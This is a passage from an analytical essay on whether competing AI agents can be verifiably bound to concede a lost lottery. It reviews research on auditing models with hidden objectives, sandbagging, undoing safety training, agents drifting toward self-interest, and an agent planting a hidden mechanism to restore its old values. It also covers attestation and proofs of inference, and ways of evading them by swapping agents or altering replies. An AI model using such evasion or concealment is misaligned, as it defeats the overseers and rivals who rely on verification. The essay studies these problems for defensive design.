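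Later work builds on an experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it, one team trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a system that scores answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. In a lottery, the training data may contain B's most valuable secrets, and B could hand over an edited version.

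Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, made the audit repeatable by having AI agents investigate the same model in place of human teams. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, extended this approach to a much wider range of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then collected questions that made the models confess and trained the models to give innocent answers instead. For half of the models, a harsher form of this training also penalised the confessions directly.

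The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of them was right. It always had ordinary chat access, and the researchers added one further tool at a time:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes many passages of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
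| A second AI model makes the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI model forces the opening words of many replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a ready-made set of safety tests | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need control over the exact text that goes into the model, but not access to its weights. Tools that use the weights raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had gone through the harsher training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat alone. The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had also gone through that harsher training. The average success rate on these models was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on the investigator's chat-only rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

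One of the hidden behaviours resembles a lottery pretender because it appears only in a particular situation. The model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the model, and tools that used the weights didn't help. But when a second AI model made the target write the user's messages, many of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. Following this up, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, though both versions had only the milder training against confession. An agent that has learned from examples to attack after losing a draw might reveal this in a similar way, by inventing users who announce a lost draw.

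These success rates are not directly comparable to the 43 and 92 percent thresholds. A's task is easier in some ways, because A only has to answer one question about B, while the investigator did not know what it was looking for. A could also use a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which often ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the attempts where Haiku could have the audited model continue raw text, it never did. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training like theirs may leave traces that make a model easier to audit.

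A's task is harder in other ways. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. There might also be no planted behaviour to find. If B's developer trained the agent to talk about accepting losses but left its goals unchanged, A would have to notice a missing change rather than find something unusual.

### When honest models look guilty

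*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, did include innocent models. It examined sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models. Some did worse than they could on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and the rest were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators. A second team of three or four people had 160 hours of working time to decide which models were sandbagging. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train them.

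The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagging model and accused all three honest ones. In the lottery, a check with these results would be worse than useless to A, because it would reject every honest rival and accept half of the pretenders.

Reading the answers failed because the first team had trained some models to imitate a weaker one. Probes did better and correctly indicated deception in a sandbagging model, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them. In a second phase, the investigators had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues warn that nobody can estimate a detection rate from so few models and only one team of investigators. The people who prepared the models were trying to fool the investigators, as B's developer might, so the setup matches the lottery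 in that important respect.

Better tools might improve these results, but they can't guarantee success against every opponent. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide some behaviours in a model so well that no feasible inspection will detect them.

### Cleaning a model without finding anything

A could instead try to remove any hidden disposition without first establishing that one exists. Taylor and colleagues found that this was easier than detection. Training on a single correct answer to a task from the test made every sandbagging model perform at its full ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging, but this doesn't matter if A only wants the hidden behaviour gone.

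The training worked only when the example came from the task on which the model was underperforming. General training against refusing requests didn't work. For a lottery, the parties would have to train both agents on examples of conceding after losing a draw very much like the real one. They can describe such a loss in detail, but as with testing, an agent that recognises the examples as rehearsals may learn to concede only in rehearsals. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models with a password may be easier to correct than models that hide their abilities because of their own goals. An agent that wants the stake is more like the second kind.

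Another approach is to change the agent's inputs and leave its weights alone. If a hidden behaviour depends on an exact phrase, rewording every message before the agent sees it will usually remove the phrase. This might stop a developer from sending its agent a secret signal to attack. It wouldn't help if the agent attacks because it has lost, since news of the loss would trigger the attack however it was worded.

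Cleaning can also damage an honest agent. Suppose B's agent accepts a loss only if A's would too, but the loser concedes in every training example. B's agent might learn to concede to anyone. B would then expect 15 against an unbound rival instead of 30, so it has good reason to refuse any training that A designs alone. The parties could reduce this risk by including examples in which the agent rightly refuses to concede because the draw was rigged or the rival was unbound. They would also have to give both agents the same training and then test that each could still tell these cases apart.

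## Could the change be undone later?

Even if A is right that B is bound today, B may no longer be bound when it loses the draw, or a year after that. Before it changed, B's agent may have arranged for its old values to come back. B's developer, or anyone else with the weights, may retrain it. The agent may also keep improving itself or build a successor, and lose its disposition to accept a loss in the process.

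### A hidden way back

An agent does best by its old values if others believe its values have changed when they haven't. Miller and colleagues describe a way to get close to this without having to pretend. The agent first hides something like a computer virus near its code, then really changes its values. After some time, the virus restores the old ones. By then the agent won't want them back, so the virus has to work against its will.

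In the lottery, this plan is worth the same 65 as an undetected pretence if the mechanism goes off while fighting is still worthwhile. It should also be harder to detect than a pretence, because the agent sincerely intends to concede. Its announcements, private plans and behaviour in a simulated loss would all look like those of a bound agent. A would have to find the mechanism, which is at least as hard as finding a hidden trigger in the weights and may mean searching machines that B never disclosed.

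B's changed agent has reason to help A with this search, because it doesn't want to change back either. Miller and colleagues predict that many kinds of AGI would take precautions against their own past selves. In their story, the former paperclip maximiser remembers being too unintelligent to have built such a mechanism, but realises that its past self might have planted false memories. It uses a lot of computing power to search for the virus and briefly considers destroying itself, but decides that the risk is too small to justify that. A can't rely completely on the changed agent's search, because an old self clever enough to hide the mechanism might also have made its successor bad at looking for it.

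Miller and colleagues point out that fear of the change being undone makes it less worthwhile, because the agent has to pay for precautions and others trust the change less. In the running example, a party can spend up to 20 on inspections and precautions before fighting becomes the better choice. That limit falls to 2 if a fight costs 2.

Concern for its reputation may not deter the agent much either. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent able to rewrite its values loses less by breaking its word, because it can win its next partner's trust by visibly changing itself afterwards. The prospect of future lotteries therefore gives it less reason to honour this one than it would give a government.

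### How little retraining it takes

B's developer doesn't need a hidden mechanism if it can retrain the agent after a loss. Fighting is worth 30 at that point, so the developer has reason to retrain unless doing so costs it more than 30, including any damage to the agent's ability to fight.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offered an early explanation of why trained changes come undone so easily. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on far less. Ji and colleagues treat the model as a way of compressing all this data. Under an assumption about how the data is distributed, they derive that when further training disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring, which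 represents the fine-tuned behaviour, stretches more.

To test this, they fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each one at three stages. In all 27 comparisons, training a model back to an earlier stage produced a smaller error than training it forward, although some differences were tiny. They then trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, followed by 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with more good training did better at first, but their performance fell faster under the opposite training before levelling off. This rebound was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion weights, and in models with more pretraining. If it applies to an acceptance disposition, B's developer can't make the disposition last just by training the agent on more examples of conceding.

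Ji and colleagues did not test the effect over a model's whole training history, and they say their assumption about the data needs checking. It is also unclear what an agent in a lottery would rebound to, because the effect pulls a model toward its pretraining behaviour, which isn't necessarily what it wanted just before the change. B's agent probably got its desire for the stake, like its willingness to concede, from later training or instructions, so a disturbance might weaken both. This wouldn't reassure A much, because a developer that wanted a fight could train the agent to fight.

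*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to single training examples, arguing that those that clash most with an aligned model's own predictions do the most to trigger the return. This could help a developer choose data for routine updates that won't disturb the agent's disposition, but only if the developer wants the disposition to last.

### Training that is meant to resist tampering

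Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make a model's training harder to undo. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) independently tested some of them. They tried nine kinds of tampering, most of which involved retraining, on 21 models with publicly downloadable weights, five of which already had such protection. They scored how fully each model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. To find the worst case, they searched over 40 settings for each combination of model and method, and counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10 percent of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

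At least one method brought every model above 0.74. Most tests used models with up to 8 billion weights, but preliminary tests on two larger models gave similar results. Training on 64 harmful examples brought a model with 70 billion weights to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller relative.

The protections did little against this. One, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model got only about 18 percent on the general test before any tampering, compared with 45 percent for the unprotected model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven protective methods, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data, once the researchers had tuned them. Booster, for example, cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the strong version of the same attack, every score was still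 at least 0.82. Such methods might protect an agent from careless retraining, but probably not from a developer who wants the stake.

A should also discount B's claims about its own protection. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers proposing a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers attack the same kind of defence, it survives several hundred steps at best.

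A weaker kind of protection could be enough for a lottery, because retraining that ruins the agent does A no harm. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability, one model's score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 percent. An agent damaged that badly would be unlikely to win a fight. A defence would be enough if undoing the change always damaged the agent so much that B's chance of winning fell to 20 percent. One of the seven methods, Self-Degraded Defense, seems from its name to have a similar aim, but on two of the models its average score under malicious attack was within 0.04 of the unprotected version's.

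The evidence is more promising for limits built in from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed hazardous biological material from a model's pretraining data instead of training the model to withhold it. The models appeared to resist more hostile fine-tuning than any earlier work had tried, though the paper notes that such comparisons are rough because the models, data and settings differ. This fits the theory of Ji and colleagues, who also suggest cleaning the pretraining data but don't consider it cost-effective.

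However, it is easier to leave knowledge out of an agent's training data than to leave out a motive. An agent that had never learned how to attack might be safe to beat in a lottery, but it might also be unable to defend the stake if it won. The parties would have to plan this before they built their agents, and A would have to trust B's account of its training data.

### Coming undone by accident

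B's agent may also become unbound unintentionally. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. *DurableUn* (2026) measured a similar effect in models that developers had trained to forget certain material. After 50 steps of training on 200 unrelated examples, the models' scores on the forgotten material rose from 0.03 to 0.44 with one forgetting method, from 0.04 to 0.11 with another and from 0.01 to 0.22 with a third. With the method the paper proposes, the score fell from 0.04 to zero. That result is encouraging, but it comes from the proposers' own test, which covered one kind of disturbance.

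*DurableUn* also found that forgotten material can come back when someone rounds the weights to fewer digits, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. The score after rounding was 0.17 when the protective training had allowed for rounding in only 14 million of the weights, and 0.04 when it had done so in 4.5 billion. If an agent's disposition to accept a loss is as fragile, A would have to check B's agent again after every update or conversion, or the parties would have to agree not to alter their agents. Such an agreement would put them at a disadvantage if they had other rivals who kept improving.

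No experiment described here tested willingness to concede a loss, which may not behave like a refusal to answer harmful questions or a gap in a model's knowledge. But if B's developer wants the stake and can still train the agent, A has little reason to think this willingness will survive. For A to rely on it, the weights would have to be kept where the developer could neither retrain them nor replace them with an older stored version.

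### Agents that change themselves

An agent that controls its own values, unlike a model that someone else retrains, will normally want to keep its disposition to accept the loss. Whether it does depends on how it wrote that disposition.

An agent that gives weight to its rival's goal wants the rival to keep the stake no matter who might attack, so it has reason not to build a successor that would fight. A penalty or ban on fighting may be less reliable. If the agent dislikes only the fighting it does itself, it can build a second agent without this dislike and let that one attack, so the penalty has to cover anything the agent builds or becomes. An agent that follows the plan it would have chosen before the draw should also follow it when designing a successor, because a rival would never have agreed to a plan that let successors attack.

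Even then, an agent may agree to a later change for some other reason and lose the disposition as a side effect. Miller and colleagues' clause against changes that are bad by the agent's first goal wouldn't prevent this, because it protects that goal and not the disposition. The parties could instead add a rule that the loser may change its disposition only with the winner's consent.

Language models that learn from their own activity seem to drift. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that safety declined in every tested model that trained on its own generated data, and that the decline grew with each round. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) studied agents that keep adapting to experience after release. Agents that were well behaved at first became more self-interested, either because repeatedly breaking the rules brought better results or because they copied others for whom it had.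 Rewarding good behaviour in training beforehand gave only limited protection. An agent that has lost a draw and does better every time it bends the agreement is in a similar position.

An agent can drift without any change to its weights. *SEABench* (2026) finds that agents that rewrite only the software around the model, such as their prompts, tools and stored notes, can develop lasting misbehaviour as a by-product. In one case, an agent that had evolved this way disclosed access information unnecessarily, while an otherwise matching agent that had not evolved kept it private. A would miss this kind of change if it inspected only the weights of B's agent.

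It is hard to say how far these results apply to value rewriting. The agents in these studies were adapting to tasks, and none had deliberately taken on a commitment that it wanted to keep. An agent that cared about remaining bound might notice the drift and correct it, much as Miller and colleagues expect agents to search themselves for a switch-back mechanism. But a more capable agent might make larger changes faster than anyone could check them, and might find an interpretation of the agreement that allowed it to fight. The experiments suggest only that a disposition isn't guaranteed to last if nothing in the agent protects it.

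An agent could protect its disposition to concede by checking every proposed update and rejecting any that would make it fight. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no program that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof constructs an update that runs the check on itself and then does the opposite of what the check implies. In the lottery, this would be a successor that concedes if the check rejects it and fights if the check accepts it. The same limit applies to randomized checks, even if they may be wrong up to a third of the time.

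This rules out a perfect check, but not a cautious one that sometimes rejects good updates. An agent that accepts only successors it can prove will concede is safe, but it may improve more slowly than a less careful rival. Moser and colleagues show that a reliable check is possible if it tests each update for a limited time and considers a limited number of proposals, but the guarantee covers only behavior during the test. They construct a series of updates in which the test score rises at every step while the true score falls. An agent could therefore test each successor for willingness to concede and still become less willing with each generation, if the failures appeared only after the test ended.

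### Trusting a successor

A successor can make further successors, so an agent that wants to stay bound has to consider all of them. The *Tiling agents* entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, describes the problem of how an agent that repeatedly creates similar or slightly better versions of itself can trust them all to keep its goals. *Embedded Agency* (2019) emphasises that an agent's future self is just another part of the world that the agent has to predict, and that it may be much more intelligent than the agent.

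Suppose an agent accepts a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable, so the agent can't vouch for a successor that reasons as it does. As Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described in 2013 and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, each agent in the line then has to use a weaker logic than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggested avoiding the problem by limiting which parts of its code an agent may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that the standard logics of knowledge and belief also fail for agents that reason about themselves, and proposed two logics that don't.

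*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a 2017 forum post, treats the problem as one of cooperation with a successor. It describes a program that has to answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program wins if it and every successor down the line say yes to chocolate. In the lottery, accepting chocolate corresponds to conceding a lost draw.

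A program that refuses all successors wins but can never improve, and one that accepts only exact copies of itself rejects harmless rewrites. A program that accepts any successor it can prove to be a winner would reject itself, for the reason above. It seems natural to ask for less and accept a successor, Y, if there is a proof that Y wins if the present program, X, does. But this rule accepts programs that refuse chocolate:

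1. Let Y refuse chocolate, and let S be the statement that X accepts Y.
2. If S has a proof, there is also a proof that X loses, because X accepts a loser.
3. "If X wins, Y wins" then has a proof too, because X doesn't win.
4. X's rule tells it to accept Y when it finds such a proof, so S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, and X accepts Y.

The post solves this by counting steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. A program X accepts a successor Y only if it can prove that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X always takes chocolate, so it can't lose in one step, and neither can any successor it accepts. So X can't lose in two steps, which means its successors can't either, and the same argument repeats for any number of steps. X also accepts itself, since it can't lose in fewer steps than it does.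 An agent with this rule would stay bound without having to prove that its own logic is reliable.

James Payor describes a different solution in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). He thinks the simple rule fails because it requires one proof of fixed length to show that future proofs of any length can be trusted. His program instead requires a proof that whenever a new successor appears, there will then be a proof that the successor is safe. This program accepts itself and every successor that the simple rule accepts. Payor calls the method brittle. For example, it rejects a program that looks for a proof that a safety proof exists, although such a program seems just as trustworthy.

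If B's agent used a rule like these, A would need to verify the rule only once, before the draw, and could leave B's agent to apply it to every later successor. But the rules work on programs that other programs can analyze exactly. They can't be applied to a large neural network until someone can prove how the network will behave after losing.

### How long must acceptance last?

B's agent has to stay bound only as long as a fight would be worthwhile, which depends on how quickly the winner can secure the stake.

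Suppose B has a 50 percent chance of winning a fight when A wins the draw, and A's defences then halve that chance every six months. If a fight costs each side 20, B will concede on its own once its chance falls to 20 percent, after about eight months. If a fight costs each side 2, B will concede at 2 percent, after about 28 months.

The longer period leaves more time for something to go wrong. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each month that B's change comes undone, and that B attacks as soon as it does. If a fight costs 20, the draw is worth about 48 to A, compared with the 30 it would get by fighting from the start. If a fight costs 2, the draw is worth about 47.8, slightly less than the 48 A would get by fighting from the start. The change may therefore need to be more reliable when fighting costs less.

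In some disputes the winner can never secure the stake. If A's defences could only reduce B's chance to 30 percent, B would always expect to gain from a fight, even after losing 20 by fighting. B's agent and all its successors would then have to remain bound for as long as the stake was worth having. The same is true if B might later become strong enough to take the stake back. In other disputes the winner might use up the stake at once, or gain so much power from it that the loser couldn't recover. The disposition would then have to last only days or weeks, and A would have more reason to worry about a switch-back or a quick retraining than about drift and successors.

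If the period is short, the parties may want to let the disposition expire, but the penalty would then also have to cover preparations for an attack. In the example where a fight costs 20, the penalty for fighting has to be above 30 at first, but only above 5 after six months, and it can be zero after eight months. An agent that knows when its penalty will end could otherwise spend the intervening time preparing to attack, which would keep its chance of winning from falling as expected.

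Once fighting over the stake would no longer benefit the loser, a penalty that applies only to that stake does the loser no further harm, so there is little reason to remove it. An expiry date matters more for an agent that has come to care about its rival's goal in general, because it would keep conceding to that rival in every similar dispute.

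## Is the agent that was inspected the one that will act?

Even a perfect inspection of B's agent doesn't help A if B puts a different agent in charge after the draw. B could build an agent that always accepts a loss, hand it over for inspection, and keep its old agent to make the real decisions. This is the easiest way to fake the commitment, because B doesn't have to train an agent to lie or hide a trigger in its weights. So A also has to check that the inspected agent is the one in charge, and this check must meet the same 43 or 92 percent threshold as the inspection.

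### Why reading the code is not enough

*Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 forum post, also treats building a successor as a problem of cooperation. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent knows the goals of a successor it builds but has no reason to believe the code a rival sends, because "any source code could be faked". Another reply supported the distinction, arguing that an agent can build its successor inside a simulated computer and watch everything that happens there. This is also an argument for rivals to build a joint successor.

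One commenter in the thread expected very capable agents to get past the problem, because war wastes resources and both sides would gain by finding a way to prove their intentions. The sceptic answered that an agent able to prove its intentions could also fake the proof. This is a good reply to evidence that works by persuading the rival, such as announcements or good behaviour. It is weaker against hardware attestation, which an agent could forge only by using a secret it doesn't have, and against cryptographic proofs, which it could forge only by solving a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve. A much more capable agent might still steal the secret or solve the problem, and its rival couldn't be sure that it hadn't.

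Clifton and his co-authors had suggested that AGIs could let each other inspect copies of themselves, and a reader asked how an agent would know that it had a true copy. One of the authors replied that this case for optimism can be overstated. As far as that author knew, no paper on programs that read each other's code really discusses how an agent could get evidence that it has the other's actual code. The theorems about FairBot and similar programs assume that it does. The authors had supposed that AGIs might solve the practical problems in ways that people can't anticipate, but the one who replied added that AGIs might equally find new ways to deceive each other.

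A could try to find out which program B's computer is running by attaching instruments to it, copying the contents of its memory and reconstructing the program from them. This might work for a small agent on one processor in a sealed room. It is much less realistic for a model spread over many chips that nobody designed for this kind of inspection, and B would be reluctant to let a rival connect equipment to its machines.

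### A chip that signs for its program

Hardware attestation gives this job to the chip. It works roughly as follows:

1. The maker puts a secret key in each chip and certifies that the key belongs to a genuine one.
2. B loads its agent into a protected part of the chip, which the rest of the machine can't read or alter. The chip calculates a hash, a short number that would almost certainly be different if any part of the program were different.
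3. A sends B a random number, so that B can't reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its secret key.
5. A checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and compares the hash with one that it calculated itself from the agent it inspected.

If everything matches, A knows that a genuine chip had the inspected program loaded when it answered. The hash has to cover the weights, the program that runs them, and the agent's instructions, tools and stored notes. Attestation adds little computation because the chip signs one short statement and otherwise runs the model more or less as usual.

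A has to trust the chip for this, but not B. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), that means trusting the maker's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and its resistance to side channels, which are leaks of secret information through things like timing or power use. Researchers have used side channels to break several designs of protected hardware. The lottery is a hard case because B owns the chip and can work on it in private for months. If B extracted one secret key, it could sign any hash.

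### Proving that an answer came from particular weights

Cryptographic proofs of inference don't rely on a chip. Their designers mostly had in mind paying customers, who can't tell whether a company offering a large model over the internet has quietly run a cheaper one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out that an outside evaluator also can't confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves. This is very close to A's problem.

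B first publishes a fingerprint of its agent's weights, calculated so that B can't find other weights with the same fingerprint. With each answer, B supplies a proof that these weights produced that answer from the message the agent received. A can check the proof on an ordinary computer, without seeing the weights.

Until recently, cryptographic proofs of inference were practical only for small models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) still called them infeasible for large ones. A month later, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs are larger and contain some of the model's weights.

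Two systems from November 2026 work on much bigger models. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system by MoonMath.ai.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active for each token | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost of a proof, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
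| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The two cost figures come from different comparisons, so they don't show that Sable is cheaper. Both systems are prototypes, and their developers measured the costs.

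The computation is manageable if the parties need to prove only a few decisions. If fights cost so little that A wants to see B's agent concede 750 practice losses, FlashProve could prove 750 exchanges of 1,024 tokens on one GPU in about two hours, and A could check them in about three and a half hours. All the answers would come from weights with the same fingerprint, and A would never see the weights. A could also use the auditing tools that don't need access to the weights.

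Sable isn't suitable for this because each of its proofs reveals a few of the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. But if A already has the weights, Sable has the advantage that A can calculate the fingerprint itself. Solberg warns that the fingerprint must never come from the server that the proof is meant to check.

### What the proof covers

Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. The same model can normally give different answers to the same message, because GPUs round results in ways that depend on their software and on how they group requests. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. Sable's version of its 32-billion-weight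 model picks the same next token as the original 86 percent of the time. The parties to a lottery could avoid the mismatch by having the whole-number version make their decisions. A would then have to inspect that version, since rounding can undo training.

FlashProve's other limits matter less for a single decision. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles only models that activate part of the network for each token, and that it assumes the model always picks its most likely next token. According to Solberg, it also accepts truncated replies. B could therefore present "I will hand over the stake" as the whole reply when its agent had gone on to write "if the other side disarms first". Sable also proves where the reply ends.

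Song's system is designed to leave the model's ordinary arithmetic alone, and it checks a random sample of the calculation after the model has answered. At its default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in a reply and still pass. Song accepts this because a company trying to save money would have to cheat on much more than that, but B would need to change only one word. Lowering the tolerance to 10 percent makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation and still wouldn't reliably catch a single changed word in a long reply.

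The mathematics is unlikely to be the weak point. Song aims for less than a one in a trillion chance that cheating above the tolerance ever gets through, which is far below the strictest limit on A's doubt calculated earlier, 0.2 percent. Software errors are a more likely weak point. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's method correct with a proof-checking program, but the fast software that people would use has no such guarantee. Help Net Security reports that the team won't promise that its paper, formal proof and working code all describe the same system.

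The more serious problem is that B could run the inspected agent, prove that it had answered "I concede", and then attack on the advice of another agent. Song says that a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the calculation, but not which machine ran it. This is good enough for customers, since producing the record later costs at least as much as running the model honestly, so a provider can't save money that way. But B would gain 30 by fighting after a loss, so it could easily afford to run the inspected agent as well.

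A proof of inference also isn't tied to a time. If a model's weights turn a given message into a given answer, they do so both before and after the draw, whatever B is running. A random number from A can show only that B made the proof recently. Conceding mostly consists of not attacking, which no answer from the model can prove.

### What the inspected agent is told

B can also cheat without replacing the agent, if the agent's acceptance of a loss is conditional. After a loss, B's developer could tell its own agent that A had rigged the draw, or that A's agent had turned out to be unbound. The agent, with the same weights that A inspected, might then decide to fight. Attestation and proofs of inference would both correctly confirm that the inspected program was running, but they would not detect that it had been given false information.

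A can rule this out only if it knows what the agent read. Sable's proofs cover all the text that goes into the model, and the customer must receive all of it, including any instructions the company added. Song's system keeps the company's instructions secret but makes the company commit to them in advance. Neither is ideal for an agent in a real dispute, which may be reading its side's defence plans. It would be easier to have the agent accept news about the draw only from a source that both sides can see and that signs its messages.

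### Comparing answers with a known copy

A third approach is for A to compare statistically what B's agent does with what the inspected agent would have done. Solberg describes one such method, TOPLOC, in which whoever runs the model records a condensed summary of its internal activity. A checker with the same weights then reruns the model and sees whether the summaries are close enough. Other methods rerun the model with the same random numbers and compare the answers.

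According to Song, these tests work well when the checker has the weights, the full text and the random numbers. An ordinary customer of a company that keeps its weights secret never has all three, but A may if the parties opened their agents to each other. The tests therefore suit rivals in a lottery better than the customers Song has in mind. They also take less computation than a cryptographic proof, since A only has to run the model again. But they give only approximate answers, and they prove nothing to anyone who lacks the weights.

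Without the weights, A has only the text, and Song says that rare substitutions are undetectable from text alone. Suppose A had a perfect way to recognise a substitute's answer and B used the substitute for one answer in every thousand, chosen at random. Checking about 560 answers would give A a 43 percent chance of catching it, and checking about 2,500 would give a 92 percent chance. But in the lottery, B needs the substitute only after a loss, so no number of answers from before the draw would reveal it.

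Some schemes avoid having to trust one party by having several computers do the same calculation, so that one honest computer is enough to expose a false result. The parties could use this to establish what B's inspected agent would decide after a loss, but again this would not show whose decision B was following.

### Who makes the chips

Attestation is the only method here that starts from what a machine is running, but it requires A to trust the chip's maker. The maker could certify a key that isn't in any genuine chip, or a government could force it to. The parties may be states, or companies in rival states, and there may be no chip maker that both consider neutral. If the maker favours A, B won't be convinced by attestations from A's chips, even though A will trust those from B's, and the lottery needs both sides to be convinced.

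How much this matters depends again on the cost of a fight. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the maker would help A forge an attestation and that A would use it to stay unbound. B's doubt is then at least 10 percent. That is well below the 57 percent that B can accept when a fight costs 20, but above the 7.7 percent that B can accept when a fight costs 2.

Song notes that attestation ties a system to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to TPUs or Trainium, the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Even if it did, a rival would have little reason to trust a company's signature on its own chip. Song makes the same objection to signed receipts, which are signed by the party whose cheating they are meant to rule out.

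Each side could run its agent on chips from a maker the other trusts, but those chips might contain a hidden off switch. Alternatively, each could run its agent on two chips from makers with opposite loyalties, and a decision would count only if both chips signed it. Forging a decision would then take both makers' help. The two chips would have to produce exactly the same result, which is possible with a whole-number version of the model. Proofs of inference don't depend on the chip maker, because A can check them on its own computer.

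### The moment when the loser decides

If B loses the lottery, A needs to know what B is running when B decides whether to give up the stake, and for as long afterward as B would gain from fighting. Only B's agent matters by then, and all the evidence about it has to come from B, which no longer gains anything by supplying it. Neither side knows beforehand which will lose, so both have to install the necessary hardware and software before the draw.

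No method shows that B will run the same program tomorrow. After answering A's question, B could load another agent, act on its decisions, and reload the inspected one before A asks again. A can shorten the time available for this swap by asking every minute, which takes little computing with attestation. Proving everything that B's agent does over eight months would multiply B's computing by 40 or more.

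B can also stop answering. Solberg notes that a server can always refuse a request, and suggests that customers count refusals or make the server commit to answering before it sees their random number. The parties to a lottery would have to agree in advance that a long enough silence counts as a breach, or B could blame a broken chip. A can't call off the draw at that point, but it would have time to prepare for an attack. If A could count on that warning, it would no longer risk losing everything to a surprise attack, and the doubt it could accept would rise from 40 to 57 percent when a fight costs 20. But B could keep the inspected agent answering while another one prepared the attack, so A would also need to know that no other agent exists, which is harder to prove.

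A stronger measure would lock B's means of fighting to the inspected agent. Protected chips can store a key and release it only to a program with a particular hash. If B's weapons, accounts or machines worked only with that key, and the chip had generated the key so that B never had a copy, a substitute agent couldn't use them. The lock could instead require a proof of inference with every order, but Sable takes a minute and a half to prove an exchange of 4,096 tokens, and a winner with such a lock would have to defend the stake at that speed. The parties could remove the winner's lock right after the draw. But the loser would still have its equipment, so A would have to make sure that no lock had a bypass, and A could check only the equipment it knew about.

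## What if an unmodified copy survives?

The easiest substitute for the inspected agent is the agent as it was before the change. B's developer can copy the weights, retrain one copy, and put the unmodified one back in charge if B loses the draw.

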